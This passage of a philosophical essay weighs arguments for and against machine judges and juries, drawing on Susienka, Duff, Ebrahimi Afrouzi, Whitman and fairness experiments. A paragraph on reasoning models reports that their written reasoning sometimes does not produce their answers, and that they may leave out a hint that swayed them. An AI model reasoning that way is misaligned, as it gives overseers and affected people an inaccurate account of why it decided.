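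The father might care why the court let him go, though he could reasonably say that he doesn't. Twelve people, some with children at home, have heard what he did and decided that they do not want him to suffer any more for it. A machine could also free him, and even print the same words on a form, but nobody would have wanted to spare him further suffering.

A court could keep a role for people who could be judged in turn without letting them convict anyone. A machine would reach the verdict and calculate the deserved sentence, and a panel of citizens could then lower the sentence but never raise it. No innocent person would go to prison because of a panel's mistake, so the strongest version of the argument from human error would not apply. The panel could still favour some offenders over others, but the machine could report whenever the panel's leniency varied with the victims' race. However,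 the citizens would have given up the power to convict and, on Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's account, part of their self-rule.

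## The respect owed to a person whose fate is decided

Even a defendant who expects no mercy may want the person who sentences him to understand what fifteen years in prison will do to his life. Susienka argues that the court owes him that understanding and fails him if it leaves sentencing to a machine, however good the machine's decisions are.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka's argument covers decisions that put something basic at stake for a particular person, such as her liberty or her health. It concerns cases where somebody already has a duty to that person, as judges have to defendants and doctors to patients. From there it runs as follows:

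1. Respect for the person requires someone to grasp what the decision means for her life and to take responsibility for it.
2. A machine cannot do this.
3. So if a machine decides, the person does not get the respect she deserves, even if every expert agrees with the decision.

Susienka calls the requirement in step 1 "bearing the moral weight". To bear it, a judge must work out that the guidelines recommend fifteen years and also endorse that sentence for this man, knowing that his daughter will be an adult when he comes home. Susienka thinks such a decision "ought not leave us cold".

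The respect she has in mind is recognition respect, a term Stephen Darwall introduced in 1977. He contrasted it with appraisal respect, the esteem we have for a fine cellist or an honest accountant. People can earn and lose appraisal respect. A judge may have none for a man who strangled his wife, but recognition respect still requires taking into account that he is a person when deciding what to do with him.

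Susienka objects that a person convicted by a machine goes to prison without any human having decided that he should, even if the verdict is correct. This differs from the familiar complaint that nobody can be held accountable for a machine's mistakes. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a learning machine does harm its makers could not have predicted, so that it seems unfair to blame them. A legislature could close part of that gap by making the manufacturer pay for every wrongful conviction, but there would still be no human decision behind the correct ones.

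Susienka argues that a machine might treat everyone alike and still recognise no one, because recognition means being seen by another person as an equal. This is a reply to the objection that a state respects its defendants by building the most accurate machine it can. The reply seems right in some cases. Suppose a child dies during an operation, and the hospital tells the parents in an automated message that is prompt, accurate and well written. Most of us think a member of staff should have told them in person, although they would have learned nothing more. But whoever breaks the news is not deciding anything, so the example only supports having a person tell the defendant his sentence. Susienka also needs to show that a person must choose it.

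She supports step 2 by arguing that AI systems lack self-consciousness, emotions and the human vulnerability that makes compassion possible. She accepts that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that this amounts to taking responsibility. She adds that even an AI that could bear the weight would lack the relationship that gives a judge her duty to the defendant, so people would still need to justify passing that duty to it.

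She is less convincing when she objects that machines judge by statistics. She writes that she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me", and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". But if nine in ten patients with a certain scan result have a tumour, a doctor who sees that result has learned something important about her patient. Human judges also rely on generalisations, for instance that people rarely confess to crimes they did not commit. And a language model that has read the whole file can respond to details that occur in no other case.

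### What the people who decide lose

Susienka also thinks handing over these decisions degrades the people who would otherwise make them. She draws on a 1937 lecture by the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy needs every mature person to take part in forming the values they live by. Dewey said that people who feel shut out lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. Susienka expects the same to happen to people who let machines work out what they want and act on it for them.

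When people judge, they remain responsible for questioning the law as well as applying it. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society every statement of what the law requires is also a question about "whether it should be followed". Legislators can set a minimum sentence of fifty years without having to look at the woman who will serve it, but the judge has to look at her and may begin to doubt the law even while applying it. If a machine applied the same law correctly ten thousand times, perhaps nobody would be prompted to ask whether it was a good law.

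That last point is instrumental. Legislators could visit prisons, or a citizens' panel could review a sample of sentences each year, and bad laws might come to light just as quickly. Susienka needs the view that exercising judgement over serious matters is itself part of a dignified human life. This is plausible for a person's own affairs. Someone who married, moved house and changed jobs whenever a perfect adviser told her to might have an excellent life, but we might hesitate to call it her own. The view is harder to extend to the courts, because most people never judge a criminal case and their lives are no less dignified.

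### Jurors who were afraid to judge

Jurors have often wanted to avoid the weight that Susienka wants them to bear. In *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008), the legal historian James Whitman argues that the reasonable doubt standard began as a way to reassure them. Medieval Christians believed that a person who wrongly condemned another put his soul at risk, and theologians advised a judge who was in doubt to take the safer way and refuse to condemn. By the late eighteenth century, English and American courts were telling jurors that they could convict with a clear conscience if they had no reasonable doubt.

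Whitman distinguishes rules that help a court find out what happened from rules that give "moral comfort" to the people who have to act on it. In a small village, the jurors might know perfectly well who had stolen a cow but dread being responsible for his hanging. On Whitman's account, the reasonable-doubt rule was originally meant to make it easier for them to convict.

Chakravarti uses this history to argue against machine jurors. She begins with the 2026 film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge gives a man accused of murder a "guilt score" of 97.5%, which he must lower to 92% to stay alive. In her view, such a score measures how much uncertainty there is, but jurors must also consider what kind it is. A juror's unease may mean that the group needs to talk more, or that the evidence is too weak to convict. Judges explain reasonable doubt only briefly, so jurors must also work out together what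 it requires. She thinks struggling with doubt in this way reminds jurors of their responsibility and gives the verdict part of its legitimacy.

Much of this depends on the possibility of error. If jurors knew that the machine was almost never wrong, they would have less reason to worry about its verdicts. The part of the old fear that had nothing to do with mistakes would remain. Chakravarti reports that medieval jurors believed judgement and punishment properly belonged to God, and that belief would trouble even a juror who was certain of the defendant's guilt.

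Whitman's history shows that this reluctance is old and that courts shaped a rule around it, but not that the reluctance is valuable. A frightened juror in 1400 might have gladly let a machine condemn the defendant. To object to this, Chakravarti has to say that a community should find it hard to lock people up, even when it is right to do so. Many people would agree, since there is something repellent about an executioner who whistles at his work. But this claim is about how punishment should affect the people who impose it, and it leaves open whether their discomfort does the prisoner any good.

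### The dignity of the judge

The dignity of a court or a judge's office differs from the dignity of the person on trial. Tamez and Symons argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* that AI mainly threatens the dignity of the office. They say that the dignity everyone has as a human being cannot shrink, though others can fail to honour it. A judge also has a social dignity that comes from her role and can rise or fall. In their example, a stranger spits near the feet of an appellate judge as she walks to lunch. He insults her but not her office, because he doesn't know she is a judge and she is not acting as one.

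Tamez and Symons think that judges command respect largely because they reason about hard cases and explain their decisions. If a machine supplies the answers, judges become overseers of its output. A judge who follows the machine looks passive, but rejecting its advice may make her look defensive or irrational. Tamez and Symons add that a machine's advice lacks what they call collegial pushback, the pressure a judge feels to think again when a colleague she trusts disagrees.

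Tamez and Symons consider the objection that fairer outcomes would be worth some loss of status. They reply partly that present tools offer few benefits and rely on noisy data, but this doesn't answer the objection if we assume the machine is more accurate. They also warn of harm to "critical social infrastructure", because people accept rulings they dislike partly out of respect for the courts. That reason is instrumental, and people might also accept unwelcome rulings from a machine with a long record of correct verdicts. Tamez and Symons acknowledge that it may sometimes be good for a role to lose dignity.

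A defendant has little reason to care whether her judge's profession is losing status. The argument also gives almost no reason to keep human jurors, since they hold no lasting office.

### Experiments on being heard

In an experiment published in 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people want a say in a decision only because it might change the outcome. They gave 179 undergraduates a target for a work task. Some students could give their opinion before the target was set, some could give it only afterwards, when it could not change the target, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who had no say did. Feeling in control of the target explained only part of the effect of having a say.

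So people seem to value being heard for more than the influence it gives them. But the students spoke to a human experimenter, so the result doesn't show whether they would have valued being heard by a machine as much.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested this with 1,710 Americans. Each participant read one story about a man named John Smith, who lost a claim for a refund on a $2,500 camera, was refused bail on a drugs charge, or got the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and each was described as highly competent. The stories also varied in whether John had a hearing and whether the reasoning was easy to follow or too complex to explain. In the algorithm's hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

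Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points less fair than the human on average. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and reasoning that was easy to follow raised it by 0.31. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story. The algorithm was rated 0.58 points lower than the human, while a hearing added 0.29 and clear reasoning added 0.30. Together, the two improvements were about as large as the gap, so participants thought an algorithm that offered both was as fair as a human judge who offered neither. They rated a human who offered both higher still. But a hearing mattered to participants even when an algorithm made the decision, and the researchers could not detect that it helped the algorithm any less than it helped the human.

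Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred the human. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that a human would better understand John's point of view accounted for 12%, and the belief that he would have more of a voice for only 2%. The researchers acknowledge that these figures rest on assumptions nobody can check. If the estimates are roughly right, a good part of the gap would close once people believed the machine was accurate, and little of the rest would be about John having a voice. The four explanations add up to only about 70% of the gap, so people may also have an objection to machine judges that none of the questions captured.

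Newer experiments add a third kind of court, in which a person reviews a machine's recommendation and makes the final decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two of them with 7,651 people, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. The human judge's review was either thorough or brief, according to a seminar announcement, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. Adding the human eliminated the fairness gap, even when the review was brief. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. One possible explanation is that human review is less reassuring to people with more reason to distrust the courts.

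Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. Participants thought AI judges were less fair than human ones, both in their procedure and in how they treated people, but thought hybrid judges were about as fair as human ones.

Surveys that ask about AI in general terms also find resistance to its use in court. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) describe a German survey on 71 possible uses of AI, in which people thought deciding legal cases carried high risks and little benefit. The resistance does not extend to every official decision. Students at a German university, asked about admissions by Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues in 2020, considered an algorithm fairer than a human committee.

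### Feeling respected and being respected

In 2004, the US Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, admitted that a machine had been signing his letters of condolence to the families of soldiers killed in war. Some of the families were furious, and he promised to sign each letter himself from then on. The letters had contained no errors, but the families wanted the man who had helped send their sons to war to spend a minute thinking about each son. A family that never learned about the machine might have gone on feeling comforted by its letter even if he had not done so.

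Participants who were satisfied by a judge's brief glance at a machine's recommendation may have made the same mistake. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human presence makes a bad process look legitimate. By Susienka's standard, a judge who signs without thinking has not borne any weight, so the court has only appeared to respect the defendant.

Popular feeling can go wrong in the other direction too. For a long time most people would probably have thought it unfair for a woman to decide their case, and few people now count that as evidence about women's fitness to judge. If defenders of human judges would dismiss a future preference for machines as habit, they can't treat today's fairness gap as proof that they are right.

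The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people are more likely to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair, which gives a government a practical reason to use judges the public accepts. The experiments also count against some confident predictions, such as the claim that no one could ever feel heard by a machine. They cannot show whether a defendant who feels heard has received everything the court owes him.

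### Hurried judges, crowded juries and a defendant who would rather be right

Before a federal judge ordered changes in 2017, bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, often lasted a minute or two. The officials who held them probably did not grasp what a month in jail would mean to each defendant. If respect requires someone to bear the weight of the decision, many human decisions fail to provide it, and replacing those decisions with a machine's would take nothing away.

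Susienka can accept this and still defend her standard. A rule against lying still holds even though people often lie, and the people in those hearings had good reason to complain that the court owed them more attention. Huq's better decision argument has less force here, because a machine that cannot bear the weight of the decision at all cannot bear it better than a tired magistrate. But Susienka's argument then supports a right to a human being who has time to think about you, which is narrower and more expensive than a right to a human decision. A state that will not pay for that time deserves little credit for having a human decide.

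Juries raise the opposite problem, since they may have too many members for any one of them to feel responsible. Susienka says that respect fails when responsibility is spread so widely that nobody notices having it. Yet Whitman, whom Chakravarti quotes, thought the unanimous jury had an advantage because its twelve members could share the responsibility and so "diffuse it among themselves". Armies have sometimes loaded one rifle in a firing squad with a blank for much the same purpose.

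The voting rule affects how responsible each juror is for the verdict. If the verdict has to be unanimous, any juror could have prevented a conviction, so none can say that it would have happened anyway. Each is as responsible as a judge sitting alone would be, even if deciding in company feels easier. English courts will accept a conviction by ten votes to two when a jury can't agree after a reasonable time. If eleven jurors want to convict under that rule, no one juror's vote is needed, and each has the excuse that the conviction would have happened without her. Anyone who wants jurors to bear responsibility for a verdict therefore has a reason to insist on unanimity.

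A defendant may not want to be judged by people. An innocent defendant would much rather be acquitted instantly by a machine than convicted by twelve thoughtful, sympathetic jurors. This preference isn't shallow, since a court also takes her seriously by believing the truth about her. Susienka concedes that some people might reasonably choose an AI judge, for example after biased treatment by human judges, and she does not want to stop them.

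That concession suggests a right that the defendant can waive, as American defendants can already give up a jury and have a judge alone try them. But the choice might not stay free. If everyone knew that the machine was more accurate, innocent people would have a strong reason to choose it, and a defendant who asked for a jury would start to look guilty. Susienka's second claim is also an objection to a waiver, because a defendant can give up the respect owed to her but cannot consent on behalf of the citizens whose agency supposedly suffers.

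A court could try to combine accuracy with respect. The machine would work out the verdict and the sentence, and a judge would study the file, satisfy herself that the result was right, and explain it to the defendant face to face. Judges already do something like this when they rely on a DNA laboratory. Susienka doubts that judges would often overrule the machine, and cites Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, that human supervisors may become "moral crumple zones" who mainly absorb the blame.

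The warning is realistic, but it describes what happens to supervisors under pressure. A judge who no longer had to sift the evidence might have an hour to spend on each defendant, which is more than many get now. Even with more time, though, she may not be able to make the decision her own if she knows that overruling the machine would usually be a mistake.

### What the law recognises

Susienka argues for a moral right to a human decision in some cases, and wants the public to debate which ones. She lists Huq among the right's supporters, although he rejected a general one. European law recognises parts of such a right.

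The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A separate directive with a similar rule covers the police and criminal courts. So a member state could in principle pass a law that let a machine decide criminal cases, as long as the defendant could ask for human intervention afterwards.

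These rules apply only when no human takes a real part in the decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, point out that this makes the GDPR a poor fit for courts, which mostly use AI to assist judges. Sweden, for example, uses a program to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and a Dutch pilot uses a language model to help judges write criminal verdicts. The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this gap. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. The rules may therefore still apply when a human does little more than pass on a machine's answer.

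The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI tools that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law as high-risk, and its rules for such systems include human oversight. According to its preamble, the final decision must remain a human activity. This is close to what Susienka wants, but a preamble guides how a law is interpreted and doesn't create rights. Article 86, however, gives a person affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system the right to ask for "meaningful explanations" of the part the system played.

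Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. It does not guarantee a jury, and several member countries have none. Whether a machine could be a "tribunal" is open to argument. In a 2020 case about the appointment of judges in Iceland, the European Court of Human Rights said that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, for their technical competence and moral integrity. A lawyer could argue that a machine has no integrity to assess. Another could reply that the court was ruling on political favouritism and had no reason to consider machines. Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law on how Article 6 applies to judges' use of AI.

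They also note that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act explains why people should be able to contest a machine's decision. Contesting a decision may help correct errors and may also show respect for the person by treating her as someone with a view of her own case. If correcting errors were the only reason for the right, a defendant would have no use for it once the machine stopped making mistakes. If the right is also a matter of respect, a court would still have to hear her even after it had reached the correct answer.

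## The verdict as a community's condemnation, given for reasons

English law allows a court to establish what someone did without convicting him. Suppose a man confesses to a killing, but a stroke before his trial leaves him unable to follow the proceedings. The court will find him unfit to plead and will not try him. A jury can still hear the evidence and decide whether he did the act. If it finds that he did, the court can send him to a hospital, perhaps for years. Even if the jury is certain and correct, its finding is not a conviction.

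The legal philosopher Antony Duff (2023) asks in *What's so special about the criminal trial?* why this hearing does not count as a trial. If the only point of a trial were to reach a correct answer, the two procedures would serve the same purpose.

### Called to answer

Duff argues that a trial calls a person to answer an accusation of a public wrong, meaning one that is the business of the whole political community. In England and the United States, the court first asks the defendant whether she pleads guilty or not guilty. If the prosecution's evidence is strong, she has a "case to answer" and needs to cast doubt on it. If she committed the offence, she must answer for it by offering a justification or excuse, or by accepting the court's condemnation. She owes these answers to her fellow citizens, and the court hears them "in our collective name".

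A conviction therefore condemns the defendant as well as reporting what she did. On Duff's account, it also claims that she failed to give an answer that would clear her. The court may not be entitled to make that claim even when she is guilty. Suppose a court convicts a guilty man who had no lawyer and learned of the charge too late to prepare. Duff thinks the conviction wrongs him, even if nothing he could have said would have saved him, because the court cannot hold his silence against him after preventing him from speaking. If his rights existed only to prevent mistakes, the conviction would not wrong him, since the verdict was correct.

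A machine that read the police file and returned a correct verdict in one second would wrong every guilty defendant in this way. But another machine could put the charge to the defendant, take two days of testimony from her and acquit her if she had a good answer. Duff does not discuss machines, but if she owes her answer to her fellow citizens, it is doubtful that she has given it when none of them is listening. A man who explains himself to his sister's voicemail has not answered her if she never plays the message. Unlike the voicemail, the machine would act on the defendant's answer, so the comparison holds only if the machine cannot stand in for the citizens.

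### The right to condemn

A father who has been drunk most evenings for twenty years tells his son, "You drink too much." "You're one to talk," says the son. He may know that his father is right. But the son couldn't give that reply if his doctor told him the same thing. In *Standing to Punish*, Vogt describes this kind of reply as denying the critic's right to make the criticism, and calls that right standing.

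Vogt sets out three ways a state might lose its standing to condemn an offender. It may be hypocritical, as when officials who take bribes prosecute a clerk for taking one. It may be complicit in the crime, for instance because an undercover policeman talked the defendant into it. Or it may be calling the offender to answer as a citizen after excluding him from full membership of the community.

English courts sometimes refuse to try people for reasons that resemble these. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Abuse of Process*, a court can stop a prosecution because a fair trial is impossible, or because stopping it is necessary to protect the integrity of the justice system, and it must consider the two grounds separately. So a court may release a guilty person even when a trial would have reached the right verdict. Some of these decisions may be meant to discourage police misconduct,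 but a state that helped to create a crime also seems badly placed to denounce it.

A machine that speaks for itself can't be accused of hypocrisy or complicity, since it has never taken a bribe or talked anyone into selling drugs. But it is not the defendant's fellow citizen, and she does not owe it an answer. Ebrahimi Afrouzi doubts that belonging to the defendant's community matters, and replies to Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, two legal scholars who think it does, by pointing to colonial courts. Judges in those courts did judge people from communities they did not belong to. Colonial courts, however, are also a good example of courts without standing. A Kenyan convicted by a British judge in the 1950s could have admitted breaking the law and still denied that it was the judge's place to reproach him.

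All this assumes that punishing people is a way of blaming them. Duus-Otterstrom and Kelly (2025), in *Injustice and the Right to Punish*, point out that a state's injustice does not directly matter to theories that justify punishment by its benefits to welfare or by what offenders deserve. Lacey and Pickard (2020), in *Criminal Law as a Regulative Public Institution*, argue that the basic function of criminal law is to regulate harmful conduct, so it cannot lose standing the way a hypocritical father can. If they are right, a machine court that could not condemn offenders would not be failing at its job.

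Kelly, in *Blame Helps Corrupt Criminal Justice System*, objects to using criminal law to assign moral blame, and thinks discrimination undermines the standing of American officials who administer punishment. Anyone who agrees might welcome a court that imposed sentences without reproaching people. But if a court told a murdered man's parents only what it was doing to regulate harmful conduct, it would leave out the reproach that most people expect.

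### A speeding penalty and a murder conviction

The best reply to Duff's argument is that if a community has standing to condemn a defendant, perhaps a machine can deliver the condemnation on its behalf. States often communicate through objects. A printed summons, for example, can order a woman to appear in court, and its authority doesn't depend on the printer's standing to give orders.

The reply works well for minor speeding. A camera records a car doing 36 in a 30 zone, a computer looks up the number plate, and the owner gets a notice and pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* distinguishes punishment, which expresses condemnation, from mere penalties, such as parking tickets, which may serve only to deter people or recover costs. The speeding notice is more or less a bill, so this process is unobjectionable. If the same camera records someone doing 90 past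 a school at home time, the reading is no more likely to be wrong, but most people would want the driver to get more than a bill. In England, he can expect to go to court.

Suppose a machine examines the evidence in a murder case and prints "guilty" and a life sentence. This differs from the summons, where an official decided to summon the woman and the printer only passed on that decision. Here, no person has decided that the murderer is guilty. Imagine a town council that buys a program to read the news and issue condemnations of massacres in the town's name. After a year, the program has issued nine condemnations, all of massacres that no councillor or resident has heard of. It would be strange to say that the townspeople had condemned them.

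When a legislature passes a law against murder, it condemns a kind of act, but it doesn't thereby condemn every future murderer. Condemning a person is a response to what that person has done, and a legislature can't respond to a murder it has never heard of. Condemnation therefore differs from things people can do by arranging them in advance, such as giving money. A woman who sets up a monthly bank payment to her brother gives him money every month, including the months when she doesn't think about him.

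Ebrahimi Afrouzi draws a different distinction between judges and instruments, which is that instruments such as traffic lights and breathalysers make no demands of their own. The law demands that drivers stop when the light is red, and the light merely features in that demand. But a legislature could give the machine much the same role as a breathalyser by passing a statute that sent to prison anyone the machine found guilty. The statute might give the state legal authority to imprison the murderer, but still nobody would have condemned her.

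This defence of human judges would still let a machine establish the facts, though. People condemn crimes that they know about only from newspapers. Jurors could similarly learn from the machine that a woman poisoned her husband, believe it because the machine is reliable, and condemn her for it. English law already makes a similar division when a defendant is unfit to stand trial, since the court can find that he did the act without convicting him. The jurors would need the power to refuse to condemn her, since otherwise they would only be announcing the machine's finding. If the defendant owes her answer to them, they would also have to listen to it, which would mean sitting through much of the trial.

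### Predicting a judgement and making one

Like Post's objection to polling, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument against AI judges separates reporting a judgement from making one. It grants the machine complete accuracy.

The argument uses two imaginary creatures that can predict every human judge's decisions word for word. A Martian calculates the movements of all the particles in the universe, and a "syntax monster" works out which patterns of words tend to follow which others. Suppose they take over as judges and each rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can say only that the particles were arranged so that a human judge's printer would have produced this ruling, and the monster only that such words usually follow such other words. Neither has even tried to show that Tom *ought* to pay, so he could reasonably "leave with a chuckle".

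Some jobs do not require that kind of reason. If the monster replaced an economist who forecasts the markets, nothing would be missing, because the economist relies on correlations too. But a judge must decide on grounds that could justify the ruling, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI systems of the kind we know decide on the basis of correlations. Their opinions may contain excellent reasons, but those reasons did not produce the result. This is an objection to Volokh, who asked only that a program articulate reasons *supporting* its decision. A persuasive opinion could meet that requirement even if a judge had reached the ruling by consulting the planets.

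A football spectator who boos a tackle only because he can tell that the crowd is about to boo may predict the crowd perfectly, but he has not judged the tackle. Similarly, a court that convicted people because courts usually convict on similar case files would be predicting condemnation without judging what the defendants did, even if all of them were guilty.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi sets a very low standard for judges. Mechanically applying a rule is enough, because a rule is the right kind of thing to justify a decision. Even a tyrant's whim meets the standard, though it usually fails to justify the decision. This protects the argument from the charge of idealising human judges, but it makes the good it defends look rather small. It would be hard to persuade a prisoner that he was better off with a tyrant's whim than with a machine's correct prediction of what a good judge would decide.

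The argument is harder to apply to juries, because jurors do not explain their verdicts, and twelve people who vote "guilty" may have twelve different reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this objection powerful and sketches three replies without being sure that any works. The first is that each juror has reasons even if the verdict as a whole has none. The second is that the judge can supply a rationale afterwards, which differs from an after-the-fact rationale for a machine's decision because the jurors did vote for reasons. The third is that jurors find facts, and correlations are good enough for finding facts, but in that case a machine could do it instead. If all three fail, the argument may apply only to trials without juries.

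### Models that reason before they answer

Ebrahimi Afrouzi expects that no advance in technology will change this. On this view, all AI makes predictions, and an AI that "decides" a case is predicting what people will regard as correct.

That description was already too narrow in 2024. In 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate, so it was not predicting which moves people would approve of. It still depended on correlations between board positions and the chance of winning.

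Language models that reason at length are a harder case. Developers train them to write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and reward them when the answer is right. Given Tom's case, such a model might write that the contract set a deadline, that Tom missed it, that one clause excuses delays caused by floods, and that there was no flood. This does address Tom's question. But it matters whether the model decided on this basis or merely wrote it down, and researchers can partly test that by changing "no flood" to "flood" in the model's reasoning and seeing whether the ruling changes. Such experiments have had mixed results. Sometimes the answer depends on the written steps, and sometimes the model would have given it anyway. Sometimes a hint in the question swayed the model and its reasoning never mentioned the hint, just as the federal judges in the war crimes experiment didn't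 mention their sympathy.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi could say that correlations produce each of the written steps. But neurons produce each step of a judge's reasoning, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that objection in the same paper by arguing that a judge's reasons exist at a higher level of description than her neurons. In a computer, Ebrahimi Afrouzi takes the corresponding level above the electrical circuits to be the algorithm's statistics. This is plausible for a program that goes straight from a case file to a verdict. But a model that works from the flood clause to a conclusion may have a further level at which it is following the clause, and nobody has shown that it cannot.

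The argument combines a claim about value, that a person's fate should depend on reasons that could justify it, with a claim about what machines can do. It still applies if the machine's decisions are assumed to be accurate. But the claim about value does not mention human beings, and Huq could accept it as one more quality of a better decision. If a machine decided for reasons, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection would no longer apply to it, but Duff could still say that the defendant is answerable to her fellow citizens.

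### Seeing the person in the dock

Some of what a judge does may come before any reasoning. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, builds on the philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea that we can see other people well or badly. A parent who feels a child shivering wraps her up at once. People can also see others badly, for example by taking an autistic person's gestures to be meaningless, but they can learn to see better. Van Grunsven considers such learning one of the aims of modern law. A judge who meets a defendant face to face may notice something about him that no legal category covers. Van Grunsven thinks a machine cannot perceive people in this way, partly because doing so requires "the ability to be affected by another".

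Van Grunsven acknowledges that judges are not good at this. Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act to give disabled people access to work, but employers won 92% of the court cases in the ten years after it took effect. Van Grunsven suggests that AI could help as a "debiasing sparring partner" that points out where a judge has probably failed to see someone properly.

Most of this argument fails the test of assumed accuracy. Van Grunsven worries that machines reduce people to data and miss what matters about them, and that they project old rulings into the future while people's moral views change. Both are worries that machines will decide some cases wrongly. Even if machines were accurate, judges and the public might stop learning to see people better if they no longer met them in court. That would be a real loss, but it is an instrumental reason for keeping human judges. The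 claim that whoever decides a man's fate should be capable of being moved by him does pass the test, and it is close to Susienka's account of respect.

### Must judges be human?

In his 1931 article "Are Judges Human?", the American lawyer Jerome Frank mocked the idea that judges could do without discretion. In *Algorithms and adjudication*, Lucy (2023) asks whether judges must be human. He focuses on hard cases in appeal courts, where the facts are agreed but the law is in doubt. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), for example, a young man who had murdered his grandfather claimed his inheritance under the will. New York law gave effect to valid wills but also held that nobody may profit from his own wrong. The court ruled against him, with two judges dissenting.

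Lucy thinks that judges of good will can disagree about such cases, and that their decisions are justified partly because they publish their reasons for anyone to criticise. He objects that nobody can follow how a neural network reaches its output, so its rulings would be neither transparent nor open to rational assessment, and it would be hard to show that they were legitimate. This objection passes the test where there is a correct answer, because a correct ruling that nobody could explain would still lack public reasons. But it concerns what networks could do in 2023, and Lucy accepts that people may one day understand how they work. The objection would no longer apply if a machine published reasons that people could follow and that were the real basis for its decision.

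Another of Lucy's arguments applies even if the machines are transparent and perfectly accurate. Some enthusiasts predict that the law will become completely certain, with machines telling each person at every moment exactly what she may and may not do. Lucy calls this a "game-ender". He argues that it would abolish adjudication rather than improve it, since courts would have nothing left to decide, and that people would lose the room to question what the law requires of them.

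Someone who only wants to know whether she may put up a fence will hardly miss that room. It matters more in a case like *Riggs*, where a citizen can read the dissent, decide the dissenters were right, and campaign for a different law. But a machine could also publish the best argument against its ruling, and lawyers could argue in front of it, so Lucy's reasoning mainly supports preserving legal argument. It also has little bearing on jurors, who mostly decide disputed facts and publish no reasons.

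## Jury service as a share in self-government

Jurors may benefit from a trial, even if the defendant cares only that they reach the right verdict. In *Trial by Jury in the United States Considered as a Political Institution*, a passage from *Democracy in America* (1835), Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that he did not know whether juries were useful to the people whose cases they decided, but he was certain that they were "highly beneficial to those who decide the litigation".

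Tocqueville was thinking mainly of civil juries, which settle disputes over such things as debts and injuries. He thought jurors learned some law from the judge and the lawyers, and had to attend to affairs other than their own. They also learned to judge their neighbours as they would want to be judged, since anyone might be sued one day. Tocqueville called the jury a "public school ever open" and attributed the Americans' political good sense mainly to it.

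In the same passage he calls the jury "one form of the sovereignty of the people", because it puts the direction of society in the hands of the governed, or of some of them. This claim differs from his description of the jury as a school, whose benefits are instrumental. A juror who learned nothing and became no less selfish would still have exercised public power. If a share in that power is part of being a free and equal citizen, it has value whether or not it improves anyone.

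Mississippi kept women off its juries until 1968. Even if the state had offered them free evening classes that taught more law than any juror learned, they would still have had a complaint, because it trusted men with a power it denied women.

However, replacing every juror with a machine would exclude men and women alike, so nobody could complain of being singled out. A defender of juries must argue that everyone would lose something, as everyone would if a country abolished elections. But citizens without juries can still vote. The Netherlands has neither juries nor lay judges in its criminal courts, and it would be odd to say the Dutch are not free and equal citizens. So jury service can't be a necessary part of that status. At most, it is one of several good ways to share power, and a country that gives it up has some reason for regret.

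### Do jurors become better citizens?

John Gastil, an American scholar of political communication, has spent years testing Tocqueville's claim that the jury is a school. The claim is hard to test because people who turn up for jury service are probably already more likely to vote. In a study published in 2002, Gastil and colleagues therefore compared jurors with one another, matching court records from Thurston County, Washington, with the county's voting records. After allowing for how often each person had voted before, they found that jurors who had reached a verdict in a criminal trial voted more often in later elections than jurors who had deadlocked, served only as alternates (spare jurors), or gone home when the trial ended early.

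They then repeated the exercise with 13,237 jurors from eight counties in seven states, and reported the research in *The Jury and Democracy* (2010). Turnout rose by about four percentage points among jurors who had seldom voted before and who deliberated in a criminal case. This time jurors who had deadlocked showed the effect as well. Civil trials, the kind Tocqueville most admired, had no overall effect, although a later analysis by Valerie Hans, Gastil and Traci Feller found an effect where the civil jury had twelve members or had to be unanimous.

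This is fairly good evidence that deliberating makes some people more likely to vote. Jurors do not choose whether a defendant pleads guilty halfway through a trial, so the comparison is a little like an experiment, though trials that end early may differ from full trials in other ways. But turnout is a small part of what Tocqueville had in mind. Political campaigns also get effects of a similar size by knocking on doors, which suggests that juries are a replaceable and rather expensive way to get people to vote. We cannot learn from turnout whether a share in public power is worth having apart from its effects.

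### Knowing better and being in charge

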